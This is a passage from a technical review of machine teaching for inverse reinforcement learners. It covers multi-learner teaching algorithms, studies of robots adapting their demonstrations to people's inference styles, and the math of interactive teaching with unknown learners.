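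$$\text{long: } \frac{2\gamma^2}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{short: } \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The long route is better if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Learner B is identical, except that the first move on the long route works only with probability $p$. When it fails, B stays at the fork and can try again. For B, the long route is worth

$$\frac{2\gamma^2 p}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-p)\big)}$$

This is more than the short route is worth only if

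$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

The 2019 version by Lopes and Melo prints a higher threshold, because it leaves out one step of discounting on the short route.

With a discount factor of 0.6, the threshold is two thirds. The long route is worth 1.8 to A and the short route 1.5, so A should take the long one. If $p$ is 0.5, the long route is worth only about 1.29 to B, so B should take the short one.

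If the teacher shows the long route at the fork, A learns the right behavior, but B infers a reward large enough to justify the unreliable route and takes it too. If the teacher shows the short route, B learns correctly and A doesn't. If the teacher shows nothing at the fork, neither learns which route to prefer. More examples don't help, because any example at the fork misleads one of them.

Melo and Lopes extend this to a general condition. If two learners have different best actions under the true reward in at least one situation, then in general no single set of examples teaches both. A teacher who knows the learners' models can check this in advance by computing and comparing the best behavior for each.

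### What this means for people who only watch

A passenger only has to predict what the car will do, not drive it. The car has one best behavior in each situation, so it never has to show one passenger the opposite of what it shows another. The proof about the fork therefore doesn't apply directly.

Melo and Lopes prove that two learners who see the same examples can still draw different conclusions about situations the examples leave out. They prove this separately for each of three ways learners can differ.

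Viewers can differ in their model of the world. If a car leaves a 30-meter gap to the car ahead, a passenger who knows that it can stop in 10 meters may conclude that it is cautious. A passenger who thinks it needs all 30 meters learns much less about its priorities. The two will then expect different behavior in heavy traffic.

Another is the discount factor. In the example by Melo and Lopes, both learners see the same two actions and then have to choose between two paths. Given what they have inferred, one path falls short of the best possible value by $\epsilon$ and the other by

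$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

For a patient learner with a discount factor of 0.9, the second shortfall is $9\epsilon$, so the first path looks better. For an impatient learner with a discount factor of 0.1, it is about $0.11\epsilon$, so the second path looks better.

The remaining difference is in the features learners use to describe the reward. The proof works like this example. A car keeps away from a stopped truck. One passenger thinks in terms of vehicle size and concludes that the car avoids large vehicles, while another thinks in terms of movement and concludes that it avoids stopped ones. If the car later has to pass either a moving truck or a stopped hatchback, the two passengers make opposite predictions. This problem disappears if both sets of features are rich enough to describe any reward, because the learners then infer the same one.

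For passengers, the robot can usually fix such disagreements with more examples. Showing the car pass a moving truck would settle what it avoids. A set that covered every situation would leave nothing to infer, but it would take too long to watch. So when viewers differ in world model, discount factor or features, a shared set has to be longer, and the robot has to find and add situations where their predictions diverge. Repeating examples that they already interpret differently won't help.

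Explaining might take less effort than adding examples or splitting the audience. If passengers disagree only because some of them underestimate the brakes, the car could tell everyone its stopping distance.

### SPLITTEACH and JOINTTEACH

Melo and Lopes propose two algorithms for classes that can't learn perfectly from one set. SPLITTEACH starts with the whole class and finishes with individuals:

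1. Compute the best behavior for each learner under the true reward.
2. Build a short set of examples that teaches each learner that behavior.
3. Show the whole class the examples that appear in every learner's set.
4. Show each learner the rest of their own set.

If three learners need six examples each and four of those are the same for everyone, the teacher shows $4 + 3 \times 2 = 10$ examples instead of 18. SPLITTEACH therefore saves the teacher time, but each learner still sees six examples.

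SPLITTEACH saves effort only by sharing examples that every learner in the class needs. If 20 learners need identical sets and one needs a completely different set, they have no example in common, so SPLITTEACH teaches all 21 separately. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* notes in a footnote that sharing examples within subgroups would save more, but the algorithm doesn't attempt this because finding the best subgroups is a hard search problem.

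JOINTTEACH shows everyone one set and accepts some errors. It looks for the set that minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert v_\ell^* - v_\ell(D) \big\rVert^2$$

where $v_\ell^*$ lists the value that learner $\ell$ could achieve from each situation and $v_\ell(D)$ lists what it achieves after seeing the set $D$. This resembles the average objective, but squaring gives large losses extra weight. The search can get stuck on a set that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so Melo and Lopes suggest starting it from a good solution for one of the learners.

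They compared the algorithms with two simpler methods in six simulated scenarios. One method teaches each learner individually, and the other shows everyone the set built for a single learner. The table gives the teacher's effort, the total number of examples divided by the number of situations in the task. It can exceed 1 because the teacher may show the same situation to several learners. Individual teaching and SPLITTEACH taught every learner perfectly in all six scenarios, so the last two columns give the average value lost with the other methods.

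| Scenario | Effort: individual | Effort: SPLITTEACH | Effort: JOINTTEACH | Loss: JOINTTEACH | Loss: set built for one learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth, where one learner can't hold two objects | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 or 17.0 |
| Addition, where one learner may forget the carried digit | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 or 3.2 |
| Randomly generated tasks | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 or 4.4 |
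| Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 or 3.6 |
| A direct path and a longer one | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 or 4.5 |
| Brushing teeth, with three learners | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 or 11.0 |

Melo and Lopes write that SPLITTEACH saved nothing in the addition and discount scenarios, but their results table shows savings in both. The paper's 2019 version reported no savings in either, so the sentence may be left over from it.

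JOINTTEACH took no more effort than a set built for one learner, and its loss was never higher than that of the better single-learner set. Losses are in each task's own units, so they can't be compared between rows.

The discount scenario shows why some shared sets do little harm even when perfect teaching is impossible. At the fork, the patient learner should take the long route and the impatient learner should take the short one. The patient learner would lose 7.2 by taking the wrong route, while the impatient learner would lose only about 0.01 because it hardly values anything beyond the next step. A teacher who has to choose one set should therefore choose the one for the patient learner. Similarly, a set shared by a robot's viewers should favor those for whom a wrong prediction matters most, such as a pedestrian over a passenger.

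Both algorithms require the teacher to know each learner's model exactly. Melo and Lopes say this may be unrealistic and suggest that a teacher could work with a distribution of likely learners instead. They did not test the algorithms on people.

### Simulated teams learning about a delivery robot

The delivery-robot simulation by Jayaraman and colleagues is closer to teaching a real audience, because the robot doesn't know in advance what each person will learn. It estimates their beliefs from their test answers and adapts the next examples. Jayaraman and colleagues also compare teaching a team together with teaching its members one at a time.

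Each interaction teaches one concept, such as how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid rubble, through demonstrations, a test and feedback. The robot represents each person's beliefs as a set of candidate rewards with different weights. It draws eight candidates from this set, works out what a person who believed each one would expect the robot to do, and picks a demonstration that would correct those expectations.

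When teaching a team, the robot chooses examples based on the beliefs of the member who knows least or most, or on one of two combinations of everyone's beliefs. The common belief multiplies the probabilities that a candidate reward has given each member's answers, so the reward keeps a high weight only if it fits everyone's answers. The joint belief takes the highest of those probabilities, so the reward needs to fit only one member's answers. If a candidate reward has a probability of 0.8 for one member and 0.1 for another, its weight before rescaling is 0.08 in the common belief and 0.8 in the joint belief.

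When people's answers contradict each other so strongly that no candidate fits them all, the robot leaves out the conflicting members and bases the common belief on what most of the team agrees on. This may exclude the person who most needs help.

Jayaraman and colleagues simulated 300 teams of three. They tested five teaching methods (the four team strategies and one-by-one teaching) on four kinds of team, from all novices to all proficient learners, with 15 teams for each combination. A novice put about 70% of the probability on rewards consistent with a demonstration, and a proficient learner put about 81%. These shares rose as the learners received feedback.

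Teams that learned together needed an average of 7.67 interactions, while teaching people one by one took 17.13. The second number is probably the total for all three people, although the paper doesn't state this. If so, each person needed about 5.7 interactions when taught alone and 7.67 in a team, so teaching the team together cut the robot's work by more than half but took about a third more of each person's time.

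People taught one by one didn't learn more than people taught in teams, although the researchers had expected them to. On average, people taught alone put 59% of their belief on rewards that fit the robot's behavior, compared with 64% for people taught in teams, and the difference wasn't significant.

Surprisingly, the four team strategies did not differ significantly overall, even though they produced different demonstrations. Demonstrations based on the joint belief ruled out the most rewards and those based on the most knowledgeable member ruled out the fewest (p < 0.01), but more informative demonstrations didn't make the teams learn faster.

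Team makeup mattered more. Teams with more proficient members learned faster and ended up knowing more. The strategy that led to the most knowledge also depended on team makeup (p = 0.02), but follow-up tests showed a significant difference only for the all-novice and all-proficient teams.

In their abstract, Jayaraman and colleagues claim more than these results support. They write that the strategies based on team beliefs lead to less variation in learning time and suit diverse teams better. But they found no significant interaction between strategy and team makeup for learning time, and they report no test of the variation itself. Knowledge in mixed teams didn't differ significantly between strategies either. The simulation doesn't demonstrate an advantage for diverse teams, though with 15 teams per combination it could have missed a modest effect.

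The simulated people also never talked to each other. Real team members might explain an example to a confused colleague, which would make group teaching more effective, or they might persuade each other of a wrong answer.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues describe an online study with people that would compare the same four strategies with one-by-one teaching. They expected teaching based on combined beliefs to need the fewest demonstrations and get the best feedback from participants, and one-by-one teaching to produce the most knowledge. The later simulation didn't support the predictions about demonstrations or knowledge. Nobody appears to have published results from such a study. More recently, Narayan taught people about a robot's behavior, but gave everyone the same demonstrations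 and tests and varied only the format of the tests, so that study doesn't show whether adapting to a group helps.

### Deciding whether to share, split or individualize

A designer can start with the cross-test, which shows how each observer model scores on the longest shared set that people are likely to watch. If every model scores acceptably, the robot should use one set and let people leave early if it can tell when they have learned enough.

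If some models do not learn enough from the shared examples, the designer should look at their wrong predictions. Viewers who are merely noisy or stubborn will improve with more of the same examples, but those who misread the examples need different ones, such as the moving truck. If only a few people need different examples, the robot can follow SPLITTEACH and show those examples to them separately after the shared part.

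Splitting the audience from the start makes sense when the groups need very different sets and the robot can tell who belongs in which group. Sorting people also takes time. In the audience with two noise levels, splitting viewers into two groups saves each viewer four examples on average compared with showing everyone the full set. A sorting test that takes longer than watching four examples would therefore take more time than it saves.

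Putting a noisy viewer in the group with three examples is also a worse mistake than putting a less noisy viewer in the group with the longer set. The noisy viewer reaches only 31% belief in the true reward instead of 95%, whereas the less noisy viewer just watches eight more examples than necessary. When the robot is unsure about a viewer, it should therefore choose the group with the longer set, provided that this set also teaches less noisy viewers.

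Teaching viewers one by one is reasonable when there are only a few of them, or when hardly any two could share a set. It may also be right when one person's mistake could be dangerous, as with the road workers, because the robot can check each person's understanding. But the robot can also check this after a shared briefing, and give individual lessons only to those who fail.

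## Working out a viewer's inference style from their answers

A robot that teaches one person at a time can ask them to predict its behavior. Their answers can show how they reason as well as what they have learned. Suppose two passengers watch the same examples and then make the same wrong prediction. One may be copying the closest example, while the other infers rewards but learns slowly. If the robot can tell them apart, it can show each passenger examples chosen for that kind of viewer instead of one set meant to suit both, but it can also misread the answers.

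### Tracking style and belief together

The robot starts with its model family and a weight for each observer model. For each model, it also simulates what a viewer of that kind would currently believe. Teaching then runs in a loop:

1. Show an example, and update each simulated viewer's belief by that viewer's own rule.
2. Ask the real viewer to predict what the robot will do in a new situation.
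3. Raise the weight of the observer models that made the answer likely and lower the weight of the others.
4. Show what the robot actually does, which counts as another example.
5. Use the new weights to choose the next example or question.

The third step is Bayes' rule again, this time with the robot making inferences about the viewer. Write $L_m(a)$ for the probability that a viewer with observer model $m$, having watched the set $D$, gives the answer $a$ to question $q$. Then

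$$P(m \mid a) \;\propto\; P(m)\, L_m(a), \qquad L_m(a) = \sum_\theta P_m(\theta \mid D)\, P(a \mid q, \theta)$$

For a viewer who infers rewards, the sum averages over the rewards they still think possible. For a copier, $L_m(a)$ comes directly from the action the copier would predict.

The robot has to track style and belief together because a single answer may not separate them. In the earlier case with ten wrong rewards, a viewer with $\lambda = 2$ puts 98% on the true reward after 3 examples, while a viewer with $\lambda = 0.5$ needs 11 to reach 96%. If the robot waits until the eleventh example to ask, both viewers will probably answer correctly, and the robot will learn almost nothing about their noise. The best time to ask is after the third example, when the gap between the viewers' beliefs is widest (98% and 31%).

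Losey and O'Malley simulated a robot that learns a person's style in this way. In their task with the plate and the cup, the robot treated the person's actions as a sign of which goal the person currently thought the robot had. A robot that kept updating its belief about the person's style gradually moved from a compromise motion to the motion that suited that person, while one that never updated this belief kept using the compromise motion.

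### Choosing a question on which the models disagree

A good diagnostic question is one that different kinds of viewers would answer differently. The usual measure is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the viewer's style:

$$I(q) = H\Big(\sum_m w_m L_m\Big) - \sum_m w_m H(L_m)$$

Here $w_m$ is the current weight of model $m$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the viewer's style.

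Suppose a passenger has seen the car merge in front of another car when there was plenty of room. The robot thinks this passenger is equally likely to copy or to infer rewards. It can ask about four new situations, with these invented probabilities of the answer "in front":

| Situation | Copier | Infers rewards | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short gap | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| A gap of medium length | 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
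| Another long gap | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| A layout that confuses everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The confusing layout has the least predictable answer but is useless for this purpose, because both kinds of viewer would guess.

Diagnostic questions work only if the observer models can predict people's answers. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), provides some evidence that they can. Lee estimated each question's difficulty by modeling the viewer's possible beliefs about the reward and calculating what share of them would lead to the right answer. The 212 participants correctly answered 86% of the questions rated easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. This supports the model's predictions about which questions people get wrong on average, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell one person's inference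 style from another's.

### What a wrong answer could mean

A passenger who gives a wrong answer may have a different style or an unusual prior, may not be paying attention, or may simply have clicked the wrong path. Suppose that the car in the last example is cautious and would merge behind when the gap is short, but the passenger answers "in front". The robot considers four explanations:

| Explanation | Before asking | After one wrong answer | After a second | After a different question |
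|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the car but slipped | 50% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Copies | 20% | 41% | 51% | 73% |
| Started out almost sure the car is bold | 20% | 36% | 40% | 12% |
| Isn't paying attention | 10% | 11% | 8% | 11% |

These numbers assume that the four kinds of passenger say "in front" 10%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. For the first explanation, the starting 50% is the chance that the passenger has understood the car, whether or not they slip. A second question about a short gap nearly rules out a slip, because people rarely slip twice in a row. But it barely helps distinguish copying from a strong prior, and a third question of the same kind wouldn't help much either.

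The robot therefore needs to ask about a situation unlike any of the examples. It could ask what the car will do behind a slow vehicle. A passenger who thinks the car is bold expects it to squeeze past 90% of the time, while a copier has no similar example to copy and guesses. In the table, the passenger answers that the car will stay behind, so copying is by far the most likely explanation. If they had answered that it would squeeze past, the strong prior would have been the most likely explanation at 55%, with copying at 39%.

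Detecting inattention takes an easy question that any attentive viewer would answer correctly, whatever their inference style. Huang and colleagues used a check like this to exclude participants.

Different wrong answers can also have the same cause. For one test, Narayan found two different incorrect paths that crossed the same amount of mud and gave the robot the same total reward. Either path would make sense to someone who thinks crossing mud carries a smaller penalty than taking two extra steps. A robot that compares the rewards implied by the answers, rather than the paths, can treat both answers as the same mistake.

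*Teaching the Harness* (2026) describes the same problem in lessons for AI agents rather than people. An agent that fails an inventory task may have misread the task, missed an item or run out of actions. If follow-up probes suggest that the agent ran out of actions, the teacher writes a lesson on asking for many items at once. If they suggest that it missed items, the teacher writes one on searching more thoroughly. When the researchers gave the teacher deliberately false profiles of the agent, it produced no usable lessons. Those profiles were extreme, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a slightly wrong profile does.

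### How much an answer is worth

The passenger table with sets P, Q and R shows how to calculate the value of a question. P scores 1.00 for the exact viewer, 0.40 for the noisy viewer and 0.35 for the skeptical viewer. Q scores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50 for the same viewers, and R scores 0.55 for all three. If the viewers are equally likely, Q has the best average, 0.600. Knowing each viewer's type would let us choose the best set for that type and raise the average to 0.750, so questioning can add at most 0.150.

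Now suppose that a perfect question separates the exact viewer from the other two. The robot shows P to the exact viewer and Q to the others:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1.00) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) \approx 0.733$$

This is 0.133 better than not asking. Questions that single out one of the other viewers are worth less:

| What a perfect question identifies | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
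| Whether the viewer is skeptical | 0.650 | 0.050 |
| Whether the viewer is noisy | 0.683 | 0.083 |
| Whether the viewer is exact | 0.733 | 0.133 |
| Which of the three the viewer is | 0.750 | 0.150 |

The first three questions each provide 0.92 bits of information, but the most valuable of them is worth more than twice as much as the least valuable. A robot should therefore use the number of bits to narrow down the questions, then choose the one whose answer would most improve the examples it shows.

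Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the question about the exact viewer gives the right result 80% of the time, whoever answers it. The result is "exact" 40% of the time. The viewer is then exact with a probability of two thirds, and P has an expected score of 0.792. Otherwise, the robot shows Q and expects 0.600. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.792 + 0.6 \times 0.600 \approx 0.677$$

The gain has dropped from 0.133 to 0.077. If the answer correctly identifies the viewer's inference style less than about 53% of the time, asking the question gains nothing, because the robot should show Q whatever the answer is.

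If each answer is right 80% of the time, asking a second question raises the average only from 0.677 to 0.679. When the two answers agree, the second doesn't change the choice, and when they conflict, the robot has no more information than before it asked. A third question raises the average to 0.704. The robot can get the same result by asking the third question only if the first two answers conflict, which takes 2.3 questions on average. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a passenger who misunderstands the question may give the same wrong answer every time.

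The robot should ask a question only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, mainly the time it takes away from showing examples. If a question would raise the average by 0.077 but one more example would raise it by 0.10, the robot should show the example.

The value of a question also depends on the objective. A question that perfectly identifies the viewer cuts the largest regret from 0.30 to 0.05, but it doesn't improve the worst-case score, because the skeptical viewer can't score above 0.55 with any set of examples.

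### Closed-loop teaching of robot policies

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) ran the best test of such a loop on people who learn a robot's reward, in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. They represent the viewer's beliefs with a particle filter, a collection of weighted candidate rewards like the one in the team simulation by Jayaraman and colleagues. Candidates that conflict with an example stay in the collection but lose weight, and the worse the fit, the more they lose. After a wrong answer, the robot updates the collection in the same way, shifting weight toward the rewards that would explain that answer.

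As in the team simulation, the robot looks for examples that would correct what the viewer probably expects. Suppose a delivery robot loses three points for crossing mud and one for each action. After seeing the robot take a two-action detour around some mud, the viewer might expect it to take a four-action detour too. The robot would go straight through the mud instead, so showing the viewer that choice is a good second example.

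After each short lesson, the viewer predicts the robot's path in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the correct path, gives a simpler example of the point the viewer missed, and tests the viewer on that point again. If the viewer fails again, the robot keeps testing and correcting them until they get one right.

Lee and colleagues compared this full loop with two simpler methods. The open loop only showed examples, and the partial loop added tests and corrections but no remedial lessons. The analysis included 204 of the 206 participants, 68 for each method. Everyone learned about two robots, one that delivers packages and one that can pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. The typical number of examples and tests was the same for all three methods, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot.

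The score was the reward the robot would lose by following the person's predicted path instead of its own best path. The paper calls this regret, although it doesn't involve a comparison between example sets.

| Method | Average loss | Average loss, skateboard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Partial loop | 0.29 | not reported |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full loop's loss was 43% lower than the open loop's (p = 0.027), and most of the difference came from the skateboard robot, which was harder to learn about. The partial loop didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The evidence for the 43% difference is somewhat weaker than it looks because, according to Lee's thesis, the researchers also counted fully correct answers, found no significant differences and chose the finer measure.

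The loop estimates what a viewer currently believes, but not how they infer. It assumes everyone infers rewards and uses the same fixed setting for how much each example teaches. Lee calls the approach largely "one-size-fits-all" and suggests fitting this setting to groups or individuals. A copier's wrong answer would look like a mistaken belief about the reward. The remedial example might still help the copier, but for a different reason.

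People's guesses about the reward also fit the model poorly. After the tests, the researchers asked participants to estimate the reward weights and checked only whether each estimate had the right sign. In the full loop, 40 of 68 people got all the signs right for the delivery robot and 37 of 68 for the skateboard robot. Many people were therefore predicting paths without even knowing which features raised or lowered the robot's reward.

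Testing viewers' understanding requires asking them to predict the robot's behavior, because their own reports of understanding can be misleading. In a follow-up study in the thesis, people who were simply given the numerical weights reported understanding the robot better than people in the full loop did, but predicted its behavior worse.

### Inferring a student's misconceptions while teaching

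ATOM, a method from *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024), comes closer to inferring style. It works out a student's prior beliefs and chooses examples to correct them. In one of its tasks, some students wrongly extend the rule for adding fractions to multiplication, and others do the reverse. If a student says that $\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{2}{5} = \tfrac{2}{5}$, they have probably multiplied only the numerators and kept the common denominator, as they would when adding. A student with the opposite misconception would get this problem right, so it separates the two types.

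After each guess $\hat{y}_i$ about a problem $x_i$, ATOM picks the student type $\alpha$ that best explains all the guesses so far:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha \sum_i \log P(\hat{y}_i \mid \text{earlier examples}, x_i, \alpha)$$

ATOM then chooses the example that would most increase this type of student's belief in the correct rule. The student guesses before seeing each answer, so every example also tests the student. But ATOM never picks a problem in order to reveal the student's type, and it treats the most likely type as certain. Ross and Andreas note that a more sophisticated version could change both.

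In simulations of students learning fractions, past-tense verbs and a numerical function, ATOM did almost as well as a teacher that knew each student's type, and better than one that guessed the type at the start and never revised it. The language model GPT-4 did better than a teacher that chose examples at random, but worse than ATOM.

In the human study, participants had ten minutes to work out a mystery function that computes $ax + b$ for some inputs and is undefined for others. The researchers created two types of student by giving participants a partly false hint, wrong either about $b$ or about when the function is undefined. They ran five sessions with each teacher for each of 22 combinations of function and hint.

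ATOM and GPT-4 scored between 0.27 and 0.28 on a partial-credit measure averaged over the session, while random examples scored 0.205. Both improvements over random examples were significant, but they came entirely from people who were wrong about when the function is undefined. For people who were wrong about $b$, neither teacher was significantly better than random examples.

ATOM identified the student's type correctly 71% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Yet they taught people about equally well. GPT-4 may have made up for its poor guesses by tending to start with small numbers, which may be easier for people to work with. The study also had no teacher that chose good examples without adapting to the student, so it doesn't show that inferring the type helped people. The simulations do include that comparison, but their simulated students follow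 exactly the model that ATOM assumes.

### Language models that adapt to the learner

Models newer than GPT-4 seem better at inferring what a learner doesn't know. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave several models a map with rewards at each point and the route a learner had taken. The learner didn't know about some of the connections, and the model could reveal one. Most of the models' choices fitted those of a Bayesian teacher that works out which connections the learner probably doesn't know. In an earlier study, many people relied on a simpler rule, such as revealing a connection to a large reward.

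The researchers then asked the models to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to teach. This exercise had improved human teaching. The models marked sensible connections, but their teaching didn't reliably improve, and some taught worse. So a designer can't assume that telling a language model to diagnose the viewer first will make it teach better. The task also concerned only what the learner knew, since every learner planned the same way.

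In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to teach smaller language models that needed help with math problems. Most of these students had a hidden preference for one way of learning, such as seeing a plan of the steps or comparing two approaches, and a filter blocked any teaching that didn't match it. The teacher had to work out the preference from the student's replies, and its reward was how much the student improved.

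Students solved 48.6% of the problems with an untrained teacher, 52.0% with a teacher trained on students without preferences, and 69.0% with one trained on varied students. The varied training also helped with types of student not included in it, though unevenly. Compared with training on students without preferences, it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 77.1% for students who wanted reasons and from 40.6% to 51.8% for those who wanted demonstrations of single steps.

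These students' types were easy to identify because, when the filter blocked a lesson, the student sent a scripted complaint that more or less stated its preference, such as a request for a step-by-step plan. A passenger who infers by copying doesn't tell the robot so. Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high school teachers to compare replies from the trained and untrained teachers, and they preferred the trained teacher's in 79.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties. No human students took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would learn more from the trained teacher.

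### When the true style is missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides the weight among the listed models even if none of them is right. Suppose the list contains only a copier and a viewer who infers rewards, and every question separates them as well as the one about the short gap does. If the real viewer is guessing at random, there is a 75% chance that after ten answers the robot will wrongly assign at least 98% probability to one of the two styles.

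Adding a model for random guessing helps the robot detect when a viewer may be using neither inference style. Suppose six of the ten answers fit copying and four fit inferring rewards. With only those two models, the robot assigns a 99% probability to copying. If it also has a model for guessing, and all three start with equal weight, it assigns a 95% probability to guessing. The robot can then ask simpler questions or go back to a set of examples that works tolerably for everyone.

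This wouldn't identify a viewer with a consistent but unlisted idea, like the participant in the study by Lage and colleagues who thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen. One solution is to predict a person's answers without modeling how they reason. *Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) does this for people learning to sort images, such as pictures of butterflies, by species. Its system assumes that a person will label similar images in similar ways. It uses each answer to predict the person's answers on other images, then shows the image that should reduce future errors most. On several sets of images, people taught this way did better than people taught with the other methods tested. To teach viewers about a robot's behavior, the method would need a measure of which situations look alike to them, and it wouldn't explain why a viewer was wrong.

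A system could also learn the viewer's way of updating from data instead of choosing it from a list. The simulations in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) did this with 50 demonstrations by simulated people in each environment. That is too many for one passenger, but a company could collect them from many passengers in advance.

### Early lock-in and changing styles

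A robot that becomes certain too early may ignore later evidence. Hard constraints are the extreme case, because they rule out candidate rewards entirely. If the robot assumes that an example has taught a viewer that mud costs at least two actions, and the viewer's next answer implies that it costs less, no candidate reward fits both. Lee and colleagues moved to weighted candidates partly for this reason. Nearly all of the weighted candidates may still cluster around similar rewards before a surprising answer arrives. When an answer fits the current candidates very poorly, their system spreads new ones over the region that would explain it.

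The same thing can happen with inference style. After ten answers that each favor copying by nine to one, the odds are more than three billion to one. If the passenger then begins to infer rewards, it will take ten equally strong answers in the other direction to bring the odds back to even.

People may well switch between inference styles. Lee's thesis includes optional comments from participants, which two coders labeled by style. Two participants each wrote one comment that both coders labeled as inferring rewards and another that both labeled as copying. Two people are too few to show how common switching is, but Lee also suspects that people are more likely to copy when tasks are harder.

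To allow for switching, the robot can mix in a small chance $h$ of a change before each answer:

$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = (1-h)\,P(m) + \frac{h}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of styles on the list. With two styles and a 5% chance of change, no style's weight falls below 2.5% before an answer. Two answers in the other direction are then enough to change the robot's mind. The drawback is that the robot also reacts more to slips, and two in a row could lead it to the wrong style.

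### Questions that teach

A question can change the beliefs it is meant to measure. If the robot asks what the car will do when the gap is short, a passenger who had never thought about gaps learns that they matter. Correcting the passenger's answer teaches them more. The robot should therefore use the answer to update its estimate of the viewer before it reveals the correct behavior, and then treat the correction as a new example. If it reverses the order, it will judge the answer against beliefs the viewer didn't hold when answering.

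Viewers can also learn from the questions themselves, so time spent on them isn't lost to learning. In the study by Lee and colleagues, tests replaced some examples in the partial loop, and people's average loss was no higher than with examples alone. Asking viewers to explain their predictions may also help, but the evidence is limited. In Narayan's study, people who had to explain their predictions did slightly better a day later than right after the lesson, while people who only predicted did slightly worse. Only 30 people returned for the second test, and the differences weren't significant.

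Viewers may still dislike being tested. A string of wrong answers can discourage them, especially the skeptical or confused passenger, if the robot only offers corrections. On the skateboard task, people in the partial loop rated the teaching's usability 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for people who only watched examples (p = 0.006), and several people in the partial loop asked for more demonstrations.

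## What feedback from the viewer buys, and when it buys nothing

A viewer's answers help the robot only if they reveal something it couldn't have computed itself, and only if that changes what it shows next. In theoretical models of teaching, feedback can cut the number of examples from 20,000 to fewer than 150, or save none. The saving depends mostly on how much the teacher already knows about the learner.

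### How long a wrong guess about the learner lasts

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, return to the student who learns an average from data. The student starts from a guess $\mu_0$ with precision $\tau_0$, and each example has precision $\tau$ (not the elimination observer's tolerance). Precision is the inverse of variance, so a stubborn student has a high $\tau_0$. The ratio $\tau_0/\tau$ is the $k$ in the earlier formula for this student's estimate.

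A teacher who knows $\mu_0$ and $\tau_0$ can bring the estimate to the true average $\mu^*$ with a single example:

$$x_1 = \mu^* + \frac{\tau_0}{\tau}\,(\mu^* - \mu_0)$$

Now suppose the teacher believes that the student starts at $\mu_0^T$, when the real starting point is $\mu_0^L$. The first example leaves an error, but the teacher thinks the lesson has worked and shows $\mu^*$ from then on. After $n$ examples, the remaining error is

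$$\mu_n - \mu^* = \frac{\tau_0}{\tau_0+n\tau}\,\big(\mu_0^L-\mu_0^T\big)$$

If both precisions are 1, half of the teacher's error about where the student starts remains after one example, and a tenth remains after nine. Suppose the true average is 10 and the teacher thinks the student starts at 4, but the student really starts at 8. The teacher shows 16, expecting that one example to bring the student to 10, but the student moves to 12. After nine examples the student is still at 10.4, and further examples shrink the error without ever removing it completely.

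A teacher who ignored the student's prior and showed 10 every time would do better here, with an error of $2/(n+1)$ instead of $4/(n+1)$. Correcting for a prior helps only if the teacher's guess is closer to the student's starting point than the true value is. A robot that tailors its examples to what it supposes a passenger believes can also do worse than one that doesn't, if its guess is far enough off.

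A wrong guess about the student's stubbornness also leaves an error that shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$.

### Correcting the guess by asking

The remedy that Melo and colleagues propose is to ask for the student's current estimate $u_n$ before each example and aim the next example at that:

$$x_{n+1} = \mu^* + \Big(\frac{\tau_0}{\tau}+n\Big)(\mu^*-u_n)$$

If the student's answer is exact and the teacher has the precisions right, one question removes the whole mistake. For example, the student says 8, the teacher shows 12, and the student ends at 10.

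When the teacher misjudges the student's stubbornness, the benefit depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. The table uses these formulas to show the size of the student's error when the student starts at 4, $\tau = 1$, and the true average is 10.

| Examples shown | Assumed $\tau_0$ = 1, really 3: never asks | Same student: asks every time | Assumed $\tau_0$ = 4, really 1: never asks | Same student: asks every time |
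|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A teacher who underestimates a student's stubbornness corrects too little each time, but quickly makes up for it by using the student's answers. If the teacher overestimates it, the corrections are too large and the student swings from far too high to far too low. In that case, asking the student makes things worse until the fifth example.

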